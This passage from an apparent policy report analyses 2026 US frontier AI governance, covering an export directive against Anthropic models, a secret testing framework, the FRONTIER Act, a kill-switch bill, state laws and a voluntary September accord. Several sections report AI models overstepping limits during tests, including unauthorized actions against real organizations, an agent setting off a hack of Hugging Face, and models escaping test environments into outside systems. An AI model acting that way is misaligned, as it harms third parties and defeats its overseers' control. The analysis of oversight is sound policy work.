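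Defenders of regulation reply that an unsafe release could do more harm than a month's delay. Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in Lawfare that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do, but could not use export controls to stop the spread of frontier AI. Neither side has quantified the damage from an unsafe release, which would be rare but could be much greater than the modest, fairly predictable harm from a delay.

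Open-weight models make the problem harder because nobody can recall them once people have copies. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on July 27. If open-weight models can hack as well as closed American ones, restricting the American ones mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

The evidence on that point conflicts. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations. RUSI agreed that the gap had narrowed sharply but thought closed models were still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits. Kimi K3's win in front-end coding does not help settle this, because building a web page and breaking into a network are different skills.

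The administration responded by promoting American open models. In August Cairncross said he wanted other countries to adopt them, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The testing framework's exemption for open models fits that aim, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some open-model developers feared it would lead customers to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved."

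### Secret decisions, company by company

Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic's models "may have been legitimate," and that another administration might have done the same. He objected to an executive that could decide in secret which models to release and who could use them. He imagined officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a model while approving a rival from a company in which the president's family had invested. He also feared they might demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

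Conner did not claim that any of these hypothetical examples had happened, but they show what the missing protections are for. A rejected organization could use published criteria to show that officials had treated it differently from others, and a right of appeal to make them explain why.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the choice of agencies. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned," and was co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill to put frontier oversight under civilian leadership. The June order gave the lead to the NSA, which has expertise in hacking that few civilian agencies can match, so moving the whole process elsewhere would lose some of that expertise. A civilian agency could still publish the rules and hear complaints while the NSA ran the classified tests.

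Free-market advocates made much the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. The Cato Institute (2026) wrote that developers would have to keep worrying about "creative" uses of old laws.

The administration replied that participation is voluntary. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* reports that in August Cairncross also set out plans to secure AI without writing new rules. Neither point answers Conner or Trahan, because a voluntary process can still favor some companies over others, and they were complaining about the lack of rules. The good reasons for secrecy apply to the hacking benchmark but not to the rest of the framework.

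According to RUSI, secrecy weakens companies because, without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and a developer that officials already distrust has little room to refuse. Anthropic was in that position in June. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

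The GPT-5.6 case is some evidence that the directive was not retaliation. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, yet officials asked it to hold back that model two weeks after the directive. Anthropic may have received a directive rather than a request because it reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5, though the company disputes that it refused. But the government left GPT-5.5 on public sale even though that model could find the same flaws. Nobody can rule out unequal treatment while the standard remains secret.

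### Dean Ball's objection

Ball's criticism carries particular weight because he helped write the AI Action Plan and generally favors light regulation. He called the White House's April request about Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime," according to Hashim. After the June directive he wrote, "AI is licensed now," and said the requirements were secret and constantly changing, according to Kahn.

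In his June 26 essay, Ball argued that even the administration did not know what a developer would have to do to win approval. Few of the senior officials involved had experience with frontier AI. The administration had hired someone with such experience to run its testing body, CAISI, but fired him within days. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement. Ball concluded that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard.

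That prediction was too pessimistic. Fable 5 returned five days later, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9. Officials approved both before the testing framework was complete, which supports Ball's description of the system as improvised but not his fear that it would block everything.

Ball wrote that nothing about the administration's basic security concerns was "illegitimate" and that he had raised them himself while working in the White House. He wanted government-certified private auditors to check whether developers followed their own safety plans. The government could require the largest developers to get a certificate, or it could reward those that did, for example with protection from some lawsuits.

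The compulsory version would be closer to a formal license than anything in the June order. Ball's objection was to licensing without known rules. Under his plan, auditors would at first check companies against standards the companies had written, an obvious weakness that he acknowledged. He replied that nobody yet knew how to write better standards and that the auditors' experience would improve the existing ones.

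Ball also had a possible conflict of interest. On June 18 Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures. He had not started when he published the essay, and he wrote that it did not represent OpenAI's views. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all shown support for the general idea of outside auditors. The possible conflict is a reason to read the essay with some caution, but he had criticized improvised licensing about seven weeks before the job was announced.

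By July the connection was causing trouble. After Kimi K3 came out, Ball predicted that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for companies to use Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was advocating "regulatory capture," or rules that protect established companies such as OpenAI. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael called Ball a "supreme village idiot," according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball then clarified that he had been predicting such a policy and did not think it was a good idea.

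### Allies and exports

The Action Plan aimed to spread American AI around the world, but Lutnick's directive cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that one program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalled that foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expected the ban on foreign users to have a similar effect, because it treated allies like adversaries.

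Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the cutoff by saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology, called it "another wake-up call." *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast with Chris McGuire, pointed out the odd result that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them reach China.

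*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, added the security argument that shutting out allied governments and safety institutes leaves them less prepared for a cross-border crisis, such as an attack on banks. It argued that this also deprives the United States of evidence such as the British tests of Mythos Preview. In early June, after weeks of talks, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, and the EU lost it within days.

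White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affect "both the United States and our allies." Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment gave a more persuasive reason to doubt that the damage would be large. He told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider, though he thought Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses.

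The loss of trust is probably real but hard to measure. Kerry counted some 46 governments investing in about 135 national AI projects, but many of those plans predated the directive. The EU had launched its program to reduce dependence on foreign technology earlier in June. None of these critics identified a large customer that had left an American developer because of the 18 days. The greater risk is that a foreign hospital or bank cannot tell what would lead Washington to cut it off again.

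### Risks other than hacking

People who want binding safety laws thought the administration was addressing too few risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The June order's threshold covers only cybersecurity.

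Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had himself called biology the "ultimate threat" from AI, in an interview that Hashim's newsletter quoted around the start of May.

A review shortly before release also does not cover what happens inside the company. Nolan reported that in July, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off key safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers would not have faced the same risk. But the models took these actions during testing, when a list of approved customers could not have prevented them. Ball likewise wanted oversight of the whole company, partly because developers use powerful models internally before anyone outside sees them.

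Kerry wanted Congress to go further and require risk assessments, monitoring and reasonable care from companies whose AI systems affect people's lives. He called fears that this would hold back the industry "overblown," because many firms already follow such practices.

The administration could reply that it began with the danger it had the best evidence for. Mythos had demonstrated hacking skills that outsiders could measure, while tests for loss of control are much less settled. CAISI can also test for other dangers under its agreements with developers. This is a reasonable start, but those agreements are voluntary too and do not require developers to fix what the testers find.

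### Who changed position

The administration changed its position the most. Ball recalled that a draft executive order, leaked about seven months before his essay, had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion." By July officials had stopped one company's models and delayed another's. He attributed the change partly to new personnel, since most of the people now making decisions had not worked on AI policy a year earlier.

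Sacks's position is harder to classify. He opposed government approval of models in May and early June. On June 13 he defended the export controls and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. About two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he said of Trump's original strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." In July he said American companies' guardrails were making the country less competitive and complained of "woke lobotomized models," according to Nusca.

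He could argue that he had always favored "targeted" action against specific dangers and had called the June controls a reluctant step. But a sudden license requirement with criminal penalties is a heavier burden than the voluntary review he helped delay in May. He would also need to explain which safeguards Anthropic should remove, since he faulted the company for weak safeguards in June and for strong ones in July.

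Thierer and Ball were more consistent. Thierer opposed pre-release approval throughout, whether or not officials called it voluntary. Ball had long considered the risks serious and wanted clear rules for them. He criticized the administration first for playing down the danger and then for improvising.

Two days after Amodei asked for officials to have the power to block dangerous models, they used a different power to block Anthropic's. Some people found it ironic that the company then complained about government control. But Amodei had asked for decisions based on outside testing, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," and the directive came with no published test results and no such safeguards.

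## What happened to the March framework in Congress and the states?

The White House hoped to turn the March framework into law by the end of 2026, but Congress had not done so by early December. The leading House bill would put legal duties on frontier developers, which the White House had not requested, and would override far fewer state laws than the White House wanted. States kept regulating AI, and the Justice Department challenged some of their laws in court.

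### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft was already circulating in March, but the bill that came to lead the debate started in the House. On June 4, two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 for comment before introducing it as a bill. The 269-page draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

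Apart from the time limit, this was close to what the White House had asked for on state AI development rules. The draft's provisions on frontier models went well beyond the March framework. Developers would have had to publish information about their models, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raised concerns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also provided for outside bodies to check developers' safety work.

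The draft's freeze on state laws drew strong objections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Reports differed on the freeze's scope. The Washington Examiner wrote that it would spare a frontier-safety bill that Illinois lawmakers had just passed, while Broadband Breakfast described a general freeze.

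On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), which narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic risks that the bill itself addressed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the narrower clause won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected mainly to the breadth of the preemption.

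| Date in 2026 | Text | Effect on state laws | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | March framework | Overrides "undue burdens"; no state rules on AI development | Expertise and planning in security agencies |
| June 4 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year block on state rules for AI development | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside checks |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties in three areas of catastrophic risk | Transparency, incident reports, audits, outside checks, emergency orders |
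| November 19 | Trahan's revised summary | Stronger state laws survive | Revision still under way |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill places more duties on larger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending on AI development count over the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies.

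| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
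| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously |

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A new laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $20 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

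The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives help that is not otherwise publicly available with a cyber weapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one.
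- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model like Mythos could fall under any of these. The definition is also much wider than the June order's hacking threshold.

These ideas were already in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement. That law used the same figures of 10^26 operations, 50 deaths or serious injuries, and $1 billion in damage. Mythos may have made it easier to win support for a federal version, but Obernolte and Trahan already had the California law to work from.

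The bill departs most sharply from the March framework by creating an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write binding rules for developers' safety frameworks and license the outside assessors. The White House had asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body." Developers would face a new regulator, new rules, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking them. A supporter could reply that an official inside an existing department is not a new body, and that the bill calls the rulemaking power narrow.

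Private firms, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would do much of the checking. This is close to Dean Ball's proposal for government-certified auditors. A very large developer would choose and hire its own assessor, so the assessor would have a commercial reason to go easy on its client. To counter this, the bill would license assessors, ban materially false reports, and have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, study each year whether the assessors were truly independent. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

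The summary describes no duty to give the government a model before release, so in that respect the bill is less demanding than the voluntary process in the June order.

### Emergency orders and the case of Fable 5

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is far stronger than any in the March framework or the June order. It also comes with most of the protections that were missing when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Fable 5 off the market.

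If section 8 had been in force on June 12, Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk before he could issue a provisional order. He would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing at which Lutnick had to justify the order, and then gone to federal court. The provisional order would have expired after 45 days. A final order would have required a written finding and lasted 90 days, and any renewal would have required a new finding. Each violation could have cost Anthropic up to $10 million a day.

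Lutnick would probably have struggled to meet that standard. The weapons part of the definition covers only help that is not publicly available, and Anthropic found that other public models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds." It may not prevent a repeat of the June directive, however, because Lutnick's letter rested on the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. A later secretary could give the same reason, use export-control law again, and argue that section 8 did not apply. To close that gap, Congress would have to address export controls by name.

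### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu of California and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses models that escape human control. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

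The bill's immediate prompt was an accident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, in which one of its AI agents went rogue during a security test and set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would apply to a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

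That definition plainly covers the OpenAI accident. It less clearly covers the danger that Anthropic described in April, which was mainly that criminals would use Mythos to attack other people's software. The model would then be doing what its user wanted, but an official could argue that the definition applied because the developer would not have intended the attack.

Open-weight models pose a harder problem because nobody can recall published weights. Read literally, a duty to keep a working off switch could stop American companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful models, which would conflict with the administration's support for American open models.

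Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also used the OpenAI accident. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors cited it as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The accident could not have inspired the bill's main ideas, incident reports and outside checks, which were already in the June draft. But it did lead another sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek an addition. In August he wanted to add language on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He also pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

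### The Senate talks

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would go further still by letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

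Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, and had not published the bill's text.

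If the report is right, two senior Republicans were considering something close to the licensing system that the White House insisted it did not run. Cruz had championed the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI rules and had wanted preemption with few federal duties attached, but by September he was apparently willing to discuss a power to stop releases as part of a deal to get it.

Mythos does not fully explain the change. Cruz wrote on X that the talks were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and did not mention hacking. Klobuchar's condition that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models fits Mythos but applies equally to other dangers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could also cite the OpenAI accident as an example. The public evidence that Mythos influenced Congress is therefore weaker than the evidence that it influenced the White House,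 where officials named it as their threshold for intervention.

### What Mythos did to the argument over state laws

Both sides of the preemption dispute could use Mythos.

A supporter of preemption could say that Mythos proved the White House right that AI development is a national-security matter. An exploit built in one state can shut down a hospital in another or a bank abroad. The best tests of hacking ability are classified, and a state regulator would have no access to them. If several states each demanded details of a model's hacking skills, foreign governments would also have more places to steal them from.

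An opponent could answer that Mythos showed how little Washington had done. In April no federal law required Anthropic to test the model, tell anyone about it or hold it back, and the June order left all of that voluntary. If Congress had passed the March framework as written, states could not have imposed those requirements themselves, as Brad Carson had warned. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner in June that he appreciated the Obernolte-Trahan draft but thought states "should continue to lead on AI protections."

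The national-security argument supports federal rules on frontier models but has almost no bearing on state laws about hiring, housing or fake images. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI and people who use it, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

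### What the states did

States did not wait for Congress. By mid-June, six months after Trump had warned them not to regulate AI, they were "increasingly" doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported when Trump signed the December order. Its SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York already had the RAISE Act. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, in May 2026, two months after the framework and a month after Mythos gave them a new reason to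 act.

Trahan's office named all three measures in July as the kind of law that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was "aimed at." The clause bars "new substantive obligations," which could mean that states may keep their existing laws, including the main ones it was meant to preempt. Otherwise, the Act would replace developers' state duties with similar federal ones, adding heavier penalties and, for the largest companies, continuous outside assessment. A state attorney general could still opt in to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal law.

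Colorado moved the other way. In 2024 it had passed a broad law against "algorithmic discrimination," or AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have helped prompt the change, but lawmakers had already amended the law once.

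### The federal challenges

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to campaign against state AI laws. Colorado was the campaign's clearest success, but the department never got a ruling that Colorado's law was invalid, and another state could still pass a similar one.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was weighing whether to suspend the ban, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Attacking this law was awkward for the administration, which had asked Congress in March for features to reduce the sexual exploitation of children and for possible protection against unauthorized digital replicas.

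On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law overrides it without saying so outright. EPIC answered that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law." A policy statement cannot settle that question, because a court would have to decide whether the conflict existed. Colorado's law was also an odd example, because the state had repealed it seven weeks before the vote (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

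The Colorado law dealt with discrimination and the Minnesota law with fake nudes, and neither was about frontier safety. Mythos had strengthened the case for federal control of hacking and other catastrophic risks, but the administration focused in these disputes on issues where the case for federal control was weakest.

In November the Justice Department created a second task force, with a different purpose. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse and is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

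### The defense bill and the next Congress

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach measures to it that could not pass alone. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for a way to revive preemption in the fall of 2025. One attempt, to add it to the defense bill, failed.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a different kind of AI amendment to the bill for fiscal year 2027. It covered "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks," according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The amendment opens with a definition of the antitrust laws, which suggests that it was meant to let competing companies share warnings without fear of a lawsuit. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which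 meant senators could take it up later.

The midterm elections changed the prospects for all these bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) reported that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expected state laws to keep differing but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

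On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption," nearly the opposite of what the White House had asked for. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

A federal floor is harder to apply to AI safety than to the minimum wage, where anyone can see which of two numbers is higher. If a state required developers to report incidents within a day but accepted a much less thorough audit than the federal law does, somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was "more protective" as a whole or only in part. Broadband Breakfast listed this among the open questions for the next Congress. Trump could also veto the bill, and he would have an obvious reason to, since he has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws.

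## Did the September accord restore the light touch?

On September 29 Trump signed an executive order giving AI a new name and a voluntary accord in which six companies promised to check their own models. The documents put no legal duty on developers, but they leave in place the powers that officials used against Anthropic in June. The accord therefore restored the light touch more in language than in policy.

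### The summer's containment failures

Much of the pressure for new rules came from accidents during the developers' own tests. In July OpenAI disclosed the test in which one of its agents set off a hack of the startup Hugging Face. Meta reported an incident of its own in early August. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (Some of these cases may overlap with the 19 unauthorized actions in the British institute's July tests, so the two counts should not be added together.)

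According to Görgen's (2026) commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI also confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission mid-year. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and had imposed the export controls on Fable 5.

In April Anthropic had warned about criminals misusing Mythos, but in this case the developers' own tests caused the harm. A list of approved customers cannot prevent that kind of accident, and a government test shortly before release may come too late, because the developer has already been running the model for weeks or months.

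Some chief executives had begun calling for a slowdown, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Read the deal*. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story came out while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage presenting new products, according to Basu (2026) in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

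### A new name for AI

In the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI." The change covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

The order imposes no duty on developers. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for the privacy profession's association IAPP, explains that the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as AI. In practice, though, companies have to deal with two terms, because statutes, state laws and their own contracts still use "AI".

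AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but Trump's term has no such threshold. Under the order, a simple program that sorts job applications is "super intelligence" if it already met the legal definition of AI.

Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super," according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

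The order could still affect the law later. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had helped prepare the March framework, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and say whether existing statutes should adopt it. The deadline was November 28. If the new definition covered different systems than the current one does, other federal rules could apply to more products or fewer.

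### What the companies promised

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it had an agreement with CAISI and had been briefed on the testing framework in August.

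The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino set out in most detail:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. It looks for risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
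- **An internal review team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all three groups and make sure that the company deals with what they have found.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

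The fourth layer could have made a difference at OpenAI, if the *Times* report is accurate. An executive who wants to launch a product can overrule a safety team that reports only to that executive. A warning that also goes to independent directors is harder to ignore, at least if those directors are willing to act on it. Independence may be difficult to achieve at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

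Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But federal law requires those audits, a regulator inspects the auditors, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The AI companies have agreed to a similar structure without a law requiring it. They can choose their own auditors and, since no common standard exists yet, largely decide what the auditors measure.

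The accord is also a smaller change than it appears. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had earlier promised to.

### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally binding. Görgen pointed out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. If a signatory never hired an auditor, the accord would give the government no grounds to fine it or stop it from releasing a model.

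The Federal Trade Commission could try to act against a company that broke its commitments. It has the power to act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy. Such a case would be difficult, because the commitments are so general that a company could usually argue it had kept them.

Trump also said he would consult the industry and then, within days, name someone to oversee the agreement, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise." He did not say what the committee could do if it found a problem. If it had access to the auditors' reports, it could at least embarrass a company that ignored them, but it would add very little oversight if it had to rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

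### Trump's case for cooperation

At an event earlier that day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and added that "we're leading by a lot." He promised the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails." After the meeting with the executives, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

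Trump's reason was competition with China, which he described as a race with no second place. The week before, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down even that. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said.

The argument depends on the size of the lead. In June, before Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, who shares Trump's dislike of regulation, put it at only six to nine months. A small lead is a better argument against delay than a large one, since a country that is far ahead can spend a month on testing and still be ahead. Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" therefore weakens his case for doing nothing. Even a strong argument against delaying releases would not apply to required audits, which can go on while a company develops and sells its models.

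Trump had also said something similar in the opening of the June order: "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register). Ten days later, his commerce secretary forced two models off the market. His September promises are therefore weak evidence of what officials would do if another model alarmed them.

### Beside the March framework and the June order

| | March framework | June order | September accord |
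|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Recommendations to Congress | Instructions to agencies | Voluntary pledge by six companies |
| Risks in frontier models | National-security questions in general | Hacking | Hacking, biology, chemistry, and models accessing systems in unintended ways |
| Who checks | No one; agencies build expertise | Government testers | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
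| When | No time set | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | During training and after release |
| Penalty for a developer that does not comply | None | None | None |
| Future law | One national standard, no new regulator | Leaves legislation to Congress | Laws or regulations possible "over time" |

The accord most resembles the March framework in that it relies on industry standards and creates no regulator. Trump also said the executives had agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs near data centers, which recalls the framework's request that data centers not raise household electricity bills.

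The accord goes further than the framework in two respects. The White House did not ask for any outside check on frontier models in March, but six companies have now promised it one. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." That sentence isn't binding, but a member of Congress who wanted compulsory audits could now quote it from a document Trump signed.

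The accord is a pledge by companies, so it does not change the testing framework. That framework comes from the June order, which remains in force until a president changes or revokes it. The accord's four layers do not include giving the government a model before release, so they cannot replace the government's tests.

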